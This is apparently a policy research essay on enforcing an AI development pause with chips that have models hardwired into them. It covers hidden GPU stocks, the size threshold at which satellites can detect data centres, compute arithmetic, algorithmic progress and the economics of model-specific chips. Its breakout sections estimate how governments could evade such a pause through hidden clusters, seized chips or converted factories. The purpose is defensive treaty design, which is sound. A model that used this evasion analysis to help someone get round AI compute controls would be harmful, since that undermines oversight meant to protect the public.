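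Those H100s could also complete a 10²⁴-operation training run in less than a week. Actual demand would be lower because the chips would seldom all be busy, but a large filtering system could still recreate the flexible clusters that the pause was meant to remove. Architecture-fixed chips might suit filters better because they can load new weights and are less useful for training.

If the hardwired chips had adapter memory, the developer could also issue a small correction that might teach the model to refuse the new requests, though it couldn't erase what the model had learned. An authority that had banned adapters to protect the model's safeguards couldn't use this repair. If the chips accepted only signed adapters, the developer could still issue corrections, and the safeguards would be protected from other adapters as long as the signing key stayed secret.

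Meanwhile, operators could restrict use, for example by serving only identified customers or disconnecting the model from the internet and other tools. These measures would help in data centres but do little for products that work offline, because the maker could not reach them.

A recall would remove the flaw itself, but slowly. It could follow the procedure in MIRI's draft, which counts unwanted chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction and bans salvaging parts without permission. If owners returned 99 per cent of the data-centre chips and 60 per cent of the products, 88,000 chips would still be in use, most of them in products. Replacements would take months to make, and the authority would need a safe model to put on them. Keeping at least two approved models in production would prevent one flaw from affecting every chip.

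Supporters of hardwiring can reply that chips are easier to recall than files because, as O'Gara and colleagues and Keep the Future Human both point out, software spreads far more easily than hardware. If the flawed model had been an open-weight file, deleting one copy would leave the others in place. Factory records would at least show who first bought the hardwired chips.

This is a good argument for preferring hardwired chips to open-weight files, but a weaker one for preferring them to a model that runs only in supervised data centres, where an operator can replace the faulty version almost at once. Knowing how many chips exist also isn't enough to recall them. A government that bought a million chips to avoid depending on a foreign supplier might refuse to return them, particularly if the supplier's government had announced the flaw.

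The authority could limit the damage by restricting what factories could build. It could keep the strongest models in registered data centres and put only weaker ones in products. It could also require a model to spend a year or two on flexible accelerators, where engineers can still correct it, before approving it for hardwired chips. Even then, factories might begin with 10,000 chips and wait before making a million. Each precaution would keep flexible accelerators in service longer, and inspectors would have to keep checking them.

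## Hidden accelerators, and how fast a pause could be broken or lifted

Hardwiring new chips does nothing about GPUs that somebody has already bought and never declared, which could go on training models even after every factory had switched to hardwired chips. As *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total, since a training run needs the same computing power however much everyone else has.

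### The missing chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public information links 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are probably in Chinese hands, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

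It is also easier to know who owns a chip than where it is. A public catalogue of the largest data centres covers only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though its compilers did not try to find small sites. Plan A expects 98.5 per cent of chips to be traced, which would still leave about 300,000 missing.

Smuggling explains some of the gap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled into China in 2024. The group was campaigning for the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require AI chips to verify their location, so it may have favored a high estimate. Smuggled chips go to many buyers, but 70,000 of them in one place would make a powerful cluster.

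Governments may add to the hidden stock themselves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that a state expecting a pause might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres that already contain them. A hardwired pause would make stockpiling especially tempting, because it would begin with an announcement that GPU production will end. It would therefore make sense to register chips before announcing the conversion of the factories, if governments could keep the plan quiet.

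Barnett, who works at MIRI, classifies failing to track existing hardware as difficult to reverse. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments start now, by requiring new chips to prove their location before they will work and by encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. Neither measure would recover chips that smugglers have already delivered. MIRI's draft agreement notes that the owner of an existing chip could decline to install the necessary update.

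Converting the factories would at least stop the number of hidden chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if no new chips can escape control, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

### How small a data centre inspectors can find

Inspectors can recognise a data centre from outside mainly by its power use and cooling equipment. Both are less distinctive when there are fewer chips.

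| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Visibility if the owner isn't hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Large arrays of cooling towers or chillers | Hard to miss |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd on so small a building | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Hard to tell from other businesses |
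| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign, and the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container |

Clusters become much harder to detect just below 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

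Electricity records are of limited use for finding hidden accelerators. A power company would notice a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night, but the load could also come from a paper mill, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. To find a 0.1-megawatt site, investigators would have to search among millions of ordinary businesses. Informants and sales records can reveal a site whatever cooling equipment it uses, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer documents.

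All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger number would be difficult to conceal. They put the upper limit at the million or so chips that nobody can account for. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post about the paper, Otto and Koopmanschap (2026) conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a violation needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and add that concealment may raise this threshold. The threshold rests on a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may well do better at finding hidden sites, but treaty negotiators can't count on that.

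### What a hidden cluster could train

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so a reasonable assumption is that it achieves 40 per cent of that speed. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. For 100,000 chips, this gives

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations a year.

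A cluster of 10,000 would perform a tenth of that, or 1.25 × 10²⁶. MIRI's draft assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic, which would multiply both figures by about 2.5.

Whether 10,000 hidden chips are a serious threat depends first on the treaty's limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above limits from 10²⁴ operations, in MIRI's draft, to 10²⁷. The hidden cluster would pass the lowest limit in three days and the highest in eight years. It could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 in ten days.

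Leading companies seldom publish the size of their latest runs, so any comparison with the frontier is rough. Barnett says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, according to the LessWrong user gw (2026) in a series of comments, *gw's Shortform*. At the upper end of both ranges, a run would take about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. But the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, according to the research group Epoch AI (2026). A gigawatt can power about a million H100s, and using a whole site of that size to train one model for four months would take 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

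A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need about four months to match the lower estimate and more than three years to match the higher. A cluster of 10,000 would need three years for the lower and 32 years for the higher. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a hidden cluster of fixed size would quickly fall behind, but a pause would give it time to catch up.

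MIRI's draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, far too few for a satellite to find. Under the same assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so they would need five years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold above which the draft bans training runs. One such cluster isn't much of a danger, but somebody might link hundreds of them. Developers are learning to train models over slow connections, and 625 clusters of 16 would add up to 10,000 chips.

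Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters in response. In the best-known methods of distributed training, each site keeps its own copy of the model, so a memory limit caps the model's size no matter how many sites take part. With a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, each site could train a model of at most 80 billion parameters using a common training recipe that needs 16 bytes per parameter. Engineers could get around this by splitting one model between sites, but those sites would have to exchange data much more often.

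A memory limit would also suit hardwired chips better than a limit on arithmetic. At 17,000 tokens per second, Taalas's HC1 performs about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so fewer than 60 of them would match the arithmetic of 16 H100s. But each has less than a gigabyte of writable memory, so under a 1,280-gigabyte limit a business could keep more than a thousand without being treated like the owner of a GPU cluster.

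### How better algorithms enlarge the hidden stock

Better training methods let the same chips produce a better model. Researchers measure this gain as effective compute, which Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains as the increase in scale that would have achieved the same performance without the new methods. If methods improve by a factor of f each year, then after t years N hidden chips will be equivalent to N × fᵗ chips using today's methods.

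Small differences in f greatly change what hidden chips can do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year. At threefold, 10,000 hidden chips could do what takes 100,000 today in a little over two years. To give the same protection, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 in two and a half years, and then to consumer hardware. Barnett gives a range of three- to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the hidden chips would make the same tenfold gain in less than seven months.

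The sixtyfold figure comes from studying how little compute later developers need to match an existing result. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* finds yearly gains of 16- to 26-fold at some levels of capability, and its author thinks that part of the analysis overestimates the rate for several reasons. During a pause, a hidden project trying to reproduce a restricted model would benefit from this faster rate, but one trying to build something better than any existing model would not, because it would have nobody to copy.

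There is also evidence for slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired the published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of every year in that period, trained small models on each pairing, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. This partly supports the forum commenter who thought that new methods had contributed only about tenfold since 2017. But the larger gain from data is a problem for treaties that restrict research on algorithms, because the better data is already public and a hidden project could download it.

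Patel and Han's figure may be so low because their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design that activates only part of the model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Companies may therefore overstate their progress when they compare last year's methods with this year's on a bigger run, but Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure every few months.

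This effect would protect a pause against very small clusters. It would offer less protection against a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in a year and would get most of the benefit of methods designed for large runs.

The newest evidence is the most alarming and the hardest to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was not in its training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. After February it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as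 fast.

This doesn't show that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips, and extra chips in OpenAI's data centres would not help a hidden cluster. The LessWrong user gw argues that the acceleration came after OpenAI solved a problem that had held back its efforts to scale up pretraining for two years. It could then apply two years of accumulated research at once, using a large amount of previously unused computing power. If so, part of the improvement is a one-off, though a hidden project that learned the accumulated methods would still benefit from them.

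To set its limits, a pause authority would need to know which explanation is right. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by this measure to inform shared safety standards. If they also reported the number of operations in each run, the authority could estimate how quickly methods were improving and lower the permitted cluster size accordingly. It could not make people forget methods they already knew. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, the same rating as the release of a dangerous model.

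### Breakout time

Arms-control negotiators use a measure called breakout time, which reflects both the size of a stockpile and what its owner could do with it. For nuclear weapons, it is the time a country would need to get enough material for a bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time to at least a year. A long breakout time doesn't stop a government from breaking an agreement, but it gives other governments time to notice and respond.

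A proposal posted on LessWrong in September 2026 applies the idea to AI. It would set the limit on permitted models so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from those models to gravely dangerous ones. It defines gravely dangerous models as systems that can improve themselves without human help or assist in biological attacks. The true interval might be much shorter than estimated, so the author aims for three years to be fairly sure of at least one, the minimum that slow-moving institutions need.

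AI is harder to measure this way than uranium. A capable model can help its owner build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone enrich the rest. The last fifth of the distance to a dangerous capability may therefore take less time than the fifth before it. That is why the proposal doesn't simply set its limit just below that capability.

The authority could lengthen breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by permitting fewer chips, and could trade one against the other. In the author's example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might be about as safe as allowing Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. If somebody leaked a better training method, the authority could withdraw the strongest permitted model or reduce the number of chips. The author would destroy the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, suspecting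 that these models are already too helpful to AI researchers.

Destroying weights is probably the weakest part of the plan. Training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves frequent backups, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, since a government that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it. A rival would have to assume that one survived, so limits on chips would have to provide nearly all of the breakout time.

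### Three ways to break a hardwired pause

A government could break the pause by using chips it had hidden, seizing chips it had declared, or making new GPUs in a converted factory. How long each route would take depends on how much more computing power a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows. The forum author thinks that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current speed. At recent rates, computing power would grow fivefold in one year and methods would improve threefold, so effective compute would grow fifteenfold. Starting from the larger frontier estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, matching that growth with today's methods would take a run of 6 × 10²⁸ operations.

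A project whose methods were improving would finish sooner if it waited before starting to train. If it waits w years while methods improve threefold annually, 100,000 H100-equivalents will then need 48/3ʷ years for the training. The total time is shortest, at about four and a half years, when the project waits 3.6 years and then trains for 11 months. The table applies the same calculation to each route. The number of chips in each row is an assumption, chosen to show the scale of the problem.

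| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | Time to a dangerous model if methods stop improving | Time if methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hidden cluster | 10,000 | 480 years | 6.6 years |
| Large hidden cluster | 100,000 | 48 years | 4.5 years |
| Declared chips, seized early in the pause | 2 million | 2.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Declared chips, seized after nine-tenths have retired | 200,000 | 24 years | 3.9 years |
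| New GPUs from a converted factory | 500,000 | About 10½ years, including a year to make them | 3.1 years |

Progress in methods affects breakout time more than any realistic change in the number of chips. If methods improve threefold a year, finding nine-tenths of a hidden stock of chips adds only about two years to breakout time, while stopping progress would add decades. If they improve tenfold a year, a rate Davidson mentions as a rumour, the large hidden cluster would need only two and a half years to break out. Research would presumably slow during a pause, though research agents running on hardwired chips would tend to speed it up.

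All these times could be too long, because the calculation assumes that AI would become dangerous only after another full year of ordinary progress. If a training run the size of today's largest were enough to produce a dangerous model, perhaps with better training afterwards, two million seized chips could finish it in two months. The calculation also leaves out inference, which a hardwired fleet could contribute to reinforcement learning or to writing training data. The times could instead be too short, because the calculation gives every chip to the final run, and a real project would need some of them to test its ideas first.

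**Hidden chips** have the longest times in the table but give other governments the least warning. The project might have started years before anyone discovered it, or even before the pause, so the response time could be zero. Discovery depends heavily on informants, who have more opportunities to report a project that employs skilled researchers for years than one that lasts months.

A government that **seized chips** would alert other governments as soon as the inspectors had to leave, but it would have large working clusters with power and fast networks. It might need some weeks or months to defeat locks and restore connections. If it had also kept the weights of a forbidden model, it could run that model almost at once, without training anything. The hardwired pause is strongest against this route, because a seized hardwired chip still runs only its approved model. But this protection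 arrives only as flexible chips leave service, so in the first years a hardwired pause would have about the same breakout time as a pause that monitors GPUs.

**Converted factories** would take longer to use, though how much longer is untested. GPU designs would still exist, since they are files as easy to copy as model weights. A plant that made hardwired chips with a suitable process could make GPU wafers on the same machines. An advanced chip typically spends about three months in the factory, and packaging, testing and installation would take several more. If memory and packaging plants were still working, a fair guess is nine months to a year from the decision to a running cluster.

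The number of wafers needed would not be much of an obstacle. One wafer might yield about 50 good H100s, so half a million would need about 10,000 wafers, and a large plant processes tens of thousands a month. A government could divert that many without converting the whole plant, so inspectors would have to watch for small discrepancies in output as well as a wholesale change of product.

The parts around the processor are a better place to build in delay. Few companies make high-bandwidth memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Each H100 uses five stacks, so half a million H100s would need 2.5 million. Since the HC1 uses no high-bandwidth memory, a treaty could close most of those production lines rather than only inspect them. A government would then have to reopen them before it could make GPUs in quantity, which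 might add a year or more. Future hardwired chips would also have to do without this memory, which designers working on larger models may not want to give up.

Few governments could use this route, because it requires authority over one of a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, though they expect it to become possible if simpler chips are eventually enough. Even so, rebuilding a dismantled supply chain would take a decade, and hardwiring would give up most of that delay in return for keeping AI services running.

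### Lifting the pause

A pause can also end by agreement, or because governments lose interest in it. What happens next depends on the chips that accumulated during the pause.

Suppose the world's 20.2 million chips have spent a pause serving approved models, and each is equivalent to one H100. If governments lifted the restrictions and companies moved half the chips to training, they could perform 1.3 × 10²⁹ operations in the first year, enough for two of the dangerous runs in the table even without better methods. If hardwired chips had replaced 95 per cent of the stock, only about a million flexible chips would remain, and the same runs would take nearly five years each. Everyone could see factories preparing to make more flexible chips, so governments would have time to change their minds.

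OpenAI's recent acceleration may be a small-scale preview of the first case. If gw is right, OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research using a large stock of unused computing power, and the loss then fell about seven times as fast as before. A long pause that kept GPUs in service could build up a bigger surplus of both. Hardwiring would limit the surplus of computing power, but researchers could still have years of untested ideas when the pause ended.

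The drawback is that society would also wait longer for the benefits of new models. A hardwired chip can't run a new model, so even after developers had trained a safer and better one, factories would have to make new chips for it before most people could use it. Companies would have to pay to replace their equipment a second time, and investors who remembered the first replacement might hesitate.

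A slow restart could be dangerous if the pause ended because somebody had cheated. The cheater would already have a cluster, while its rivals might need a year to make their first GPUs. The rivals could respond with sanctions or force instead, but a government with no other way to catch up might resort to force sooner. MIRI's draft acknowledges that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement to race it.

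Ending a pause by agreement needn't require a rapid restart. MIRI's draft suggests conditions for lifting its restrictions, including a long record of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI pursue its developers' intended goals) and a single development project under global monitoring. That project could begin with the flexible chips researchers kept during the pause, while factories gradually made more.

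Governments might want a larger reserve in case they needed to restart quickly. They could seal several hundred thousand GPUs at sites where inspectors from rival states held separate keys. But a reserve that allowed a lawful restart in a month would also allow the host government to break the pause in about a month if it ignored the locks. Dividing the reserve between rival countries would leave each with fewer chips to seize, though it would also let each restart without the other's consent.

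## Would the market build hardwired chips without being told to?

A hardwired pause would be easier to start if companies already wanted hardwired chips, because governments would only have to speed up a change already under way. The industry is specialising. AMD, the second-largest maker of GPUs, bought Taalas in 2026, and Google reportedly considered building its Gemini models into silicon. But most of the money has gone into chips that can still load new models.

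### Reasons to specialise

According to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026), AMD says that inference has become the largest use of AI computing and that customers now consider its cost first when choosing accelerators. AMD has an interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound. A company trains a model once and then runs it for as long as customers use it, so a small saving on each token adds up.

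Hardwired chips could save energy by avoiding much of the data movement that, AI Central estimates, takes roughly 90 per cent of the energy modern accelerators use. Bajic claims that the HC1 uses a tenth of the power of current hardware. The Next Platform reports that a server with ten HC1 cards draws 2,500 watts. If each card produces 17,000 tokens per second, a million tokens take about 0.004 kilowatt-hours, which would cost a thirtieth of a cent at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even with ten times the energy use, the electricity would cost only a third of a cent. Power matters more as a physical limit, because a data centre that can't get a bigger grid connection can serve more customers only if each token takes less energy.

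Hardwired chips could also avoid shortages. High-bandwidth memory is expensive and scarce, and the HC1 uses none. The chip also needs no liquid cooling, so operators could install it in older, air-cooled data centres, according to TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), a summary of an interview with Bajic.

Some customers will also pay for speed. AMD and Cerebras have announced a joint system in which AMD's GPUs process the user's request and Cerebras's chips generate the answer. The companies presumably expect people to pay for faster replies.

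### Reasons to stay flexible

Nvidia has succeeded partly because developers can easily adapt its chips to different models, as Palazzolo notes in *The Startup Flipping Nvidia's Playbook on its Head*. It has also spent more than a decade building CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program GPUs. Rival chips have to fit into systems that engineers built around CUDA. Fitting in is less of a problem for hardwired chips than for other newcomers, because nobody has to write programs for them and a customer who buys answers over the internet may never know which chip produced them.

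Uncertain demand is a bigger problem. Suppose a company serves ten equally popular models, and demand for each typically varies by 30 per cent around its average. If the variations are independent, total demand varies by only about 9.5 per cent, because a busy day for one model is often a quiet day for another. A company using GPUs can move them between models, so it needs spare capacity only for variation in the total. With hardwired chips, it needs spares for each model, and if customers abandon one of the ten, that model's chips have no other use.

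Models also go out of date. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the model on the HC1 dated from July 2024, so it was 19 months old when Taalas launched the chip. In February 2026 Taalas told Reuters reporter Cherney that it planned to have a processor for a cutting-edge model, such as GPT-5.2, by the end of the year, but OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by September.

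Better GPUs are a separate threat to hardwired chips. Nvidia claims, according to Turing Post, that its Rubin platform will cut the cost of a token by up to a factor of ten compared with Blackwell, the previous generation. Rubin was due to enter large-scale production in the second half of 2026. A hardwired chip with a large cost advantage over Blackwell might lose it when Rubin arrives, even if the chip's model were still the best available.

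### Google's Frozen chips

Google is better placed than almost any other company to hardwire a model. It designs both its models and its chips, runs its own data centres and knows how heavily people use Gemini. On 20 July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google was working on a chip informally called Frozen v2. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the project.

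The original Frozen design would have built Gemini's weights into the chip. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, led the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, which summarises the report. Google set the design aside because each chip would have run only one version of Gemini, and for too short a time.

Frozen v2 would hardwire part of Gemini's architecture but leave the weights replaceable. Google's current AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), can run many different models, so they have to determine how to carry out each model's calculations as they run. Frozen v2 would have some of those steps settled in its design, and it would move less data. Engineers on the project expect it to produce six to ten times as many tokens per unit of energy as the newest TPUs. Google could deploy Frozen v2 as early as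 2028, but it would make fewer of these chips than TPUs and treat this generation partly as a trial. It reportedly hasn't decided how much of the architecture to hardwire.

The sources said Google was responding in part to a shortage of computing power so severe that its cloud business had turned customers away. Zhidongxi's *谷歌被曝要把Gemini“写进”芯片* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that the shortage caused friction inside the company.

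Google has confirmed almost none of this. A spokesperson said that its researchers keep testing ways to make its systems more efficient and that not every project goes into production. The spokesperson did not confirm the efficiency figure, the 2028 date or the reason for dropping the first design, and Google appears to have announced nothing further by early December. The six-to-tenfold gain is therefore the engineers' forecast for a chip they haven't finished designing.

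Google has announced a milder kind of specialisation. In April 2026 it split the eighth generation of its TPUs into the 8t, for training, and the 8i, for inference (SiliconANGLE, *Google reportedly developing ‘Frozen v2’ AI chip optimized for Gemini models*, 2026). Labelling a chip for inference doesn't guarantee that it can't be used for training. Google introduced the previous generation, Ironwood, as its first TPU designed specifically for inference, but its documentation also describes the chip as suitable for large-scale training.

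If the report about Frozen is right, it is the best available evidence of what the market would do without a pause. Google, which was as well placed as any company to build hardwired chips, reportedly considered fixing the weights but chose to fix only the architecture. That choice loses most of the benefit for a pause, because Frozen v2, like Sohu, could load a forbidden model or help to train a new one. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* predicts that Google will keep the chips for itself, since they would be useful only while Gemini's architecture stayed the same. Inspectors would then at least know where to look for them.

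### Where the money has gone

Taalas raised $169 million in February 2026, bringing its total to more than $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Taalas raises $169M in funding to develop model-specific AI chips* (2026). A team of 24 had produced its HC1 chip for only about $30 million. But Taalas launched the chip without naming a customer. Bajic told TBPN that, before pursuing the largest cloud companies, Taalas wanted to use its public service to attract customers and prove how quickly it could produce a new chip.

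AMD bought Taalas before it had a long list of customers. The deal closed on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (Park, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료*). The price is high for a company that had spent so little, but AMD may be paying more for the engineers and their two-month design process than for the HC1. Futurum "would not assume the HC1 line continues in its current form". It expects AMD to use the team to tailor chips to large customers, as it did when it designed a GPU with Meta. Three days after the deal closed, LeMagIT reported in *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) that nobody yet knew how AMD would combine the technology with its other products.

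Nvidia made a much larger bet on inference. In December 2025 it agreed to license technology from Groq in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, and Groq's founder and president joined Nvidia. The deal led to the Groq 3, which Nvidia unveiled the following March, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Groq's chips are designed for fast inference but can run different models.

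MatX, another start-up, raised $500 million in a single round, more than twice what Taalas had raised in total. Its chip will be programmable, and the company wants it to beat Nvidia's GPUs at training as well as inference. Turing Post expects shipments to begin in 2027. Etched, whose Sohu chip fixes the model architecture, has also attracted investors, but they are still helping it find buyers. Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm, describes spending an afternoon with Etched in Paris coffee shops, talking to potential customers.

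The toughest competitor for hardwired chips may be OpenAI's processor, Jalapeño. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that it produced more tokens per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell in almost every scenario tested. It is also programmable enough that OpenAI used its coding agent to get the video game *Doom* running on it. If a programmable chip can save this much energy, buyers have less reason to give up flexibility to save more.

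### How long a model has to last

The choice between a hardwired chip and a flexible one depends mainly on how long the model stays in use. Let C be the price of a flexible accelerator and L the number of months it stays in service. Let r be the price of enough hardwired chips to produce the same output, as a fraction of C, and M the number of months for which their model stays in service. The accelerator costs C/L a month and the hardwired chips cost rC/M. The hardwired chips are therefore cheaper when

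M > rL.

If hardwired chips cost a quarter as much as the accelerator they replace, and the accelerator lasts 48 months, the model has to stay in service for more than 12 months for the hardwired chips to be cheaper per month. An accelerator that costs $40,000, about the price of an H100, comes to $833 a month over its life. The hardwired chips would cost $10,000, which comes to $1,667 a month if the model lasts six months and $417 if it lasts two years.

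Savings on electricity change the answer only slightly. An H100 and its cooling use about a kilowatt, which costs $58 a month at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the hardwired chips used a tenth as much, the break-even point would fall from 12 months to a little over 11. A company in Google's position might accept a shorter chip life, because it could use the power it saved to serve customers it now turns away.

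Fabrication time and falling demand could both lengthen the time a model must last for its chips to break even. Fabrication takes about two months after the model is finished (compared with about six for a whole Blackwell processor, according to Cherney), so the model would have to last 14 months from completion to give the chips a year in service. Demand may also fall before the model is retired. If the chips ran at full capacity for six months and half capacity after that, they would need 18 months in service to do a year's worth of work.

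The ratio r is the least certain number. Bajic says that the HC1 costs one-twentieth as much to build as current hardware. If customers could buy it at the same discount, the break-even point against a 48-month accelerator would be 2.4 months, close to the three months Bajic gave TBPN. But for a DeepSeek R1 system, which would need about 30 different chip designs, Bajic's condition was that the customer be "willing to commit to this [chip/model] for a year". Three months implies that r is one-sixteenth, and a year implies one-quarter. The longer period seems a better guide for leading models, which are too big for a single chip.

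By that standard, most leading models probably don't last long enough. *AI baked into silicon* observed that new ones appear about every six months. The arrival of GPT-6 so soon after GPT-5.2 makes it hard to believe The Next Platform's argument in February that the gaps between major releases were getting longer. But companies keep using old models after better ones appear. Bajic points out that GPT-3.5 still had significant commercial use in early 2026, years after its release, and that users complained when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. But Turing Post suspects that many businesses change models more often than they admit. Little public data exists on how long models stay in service, so we can say only that some older models would pass a 12-month test and that a buyer would struggle to predict which ones.

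Architecture-fixed chips make the test harder to pass. If they cost half as much as flexible accelerators for the same output and could load new models for the full 48 months, the monthly costs would be as follows.

| How long each model stays in service | Hardwired chips | Architecture-fixed chips | Flexible accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1,667 | $417 | $833 |
| 12 months | $833 | $417 | $833 |
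| 24 months | $417 | $417 | $833 |
| 48 months | $208 | $417 | $833 |

On these assumptions, a model has to last two years before hardwiring is the cheapest choice. The 50 per cent saving is only an example. If developers changed the architecture after two years, the architecture-fixed chips would cost as much per month as the flexible accelerator. But whatever the exact figures, where architectures last much longer than individual models, buyers have good reason to fix the architecture but not the weights, as Google reportedly did.

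### What a pause would change

A pause would make hardwired chips more attractive to buyers. If nobody could release a better model, an approved one might stay in use until its chips wore out. After 48 months of service, the hardwired chips in the table would have cost a quarter as much as the flexible accelerator and half as much as the architecture-fixed chips. Once factories stopped making flexible accelerators, buyers also wouldn't have to worry that a new GPU would undercut their purchase.

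A pause could create its own market for hardwired chips. Governments might have to order the first ones, but companies would then have a commercial reason to buy more. While models keep improving, though, buyers favour chips that can load the next model, so governments can't wait for commercial progress to make a pause enforceable.

Buyers would choose hardwired chips only if they believed the pause would last. Suppose a buyer thinks the pause has the same chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse would immediately make hardwired chips worthless. If the annual chance were 40 per cent, chips that could run for 48 months would have an expected service life of about 20 months. That would be long enough to make them cheaper than a flexible accelerator, but not cheaper than architecture-fixed chips. Hardwired chips would become the cheapest option only if the annual chance fell below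 about a third. Governments that wanted hardwired chips sooner could ban the alternatives, or promise compensation if the pause ended early.

The provisional whitelist creates a similar risk. Buyers have a reason not to hardwire a model that the authority might withdraw next year. A trial period on flexible accelerators before hardwiring would reassure them.

Commercial demand could help fill new data centres with hardwired chips, but even a secure pause would not persuade most companies to scrap the GPUs they already own. The break-even formula compares two new purchases, whereas the owner of a working GPU has already paid for it. Replacing it with $10,000 of hardwired chips would save about $53 a month in electricity, so the purchase would take nearly 16 years to pay for itself. An owner short of power might still replace some GPUs to serve more customers. Governments would probably have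 to buy the remaining GPUs or order their retirement.

### Small models with steady work

Hardwiring doesn't necessarily need a pause when the model is small and specialised. A model that transcribes speech or reads invoices stays useful when a better chatbot appears, so a company may be happy to run it for years. Such models would also fit on one chip, since HC2 should hold about 20 billion parameters. *AI baked into silicon* predicts demand from makers of wearable devices and from companies that have settled on one model.

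Bajic is more cautious about consumer products. TBPN Digest reports that Taalas has set them aside for now, partly because AI accessories have been "five years away for multiple sets of five years".

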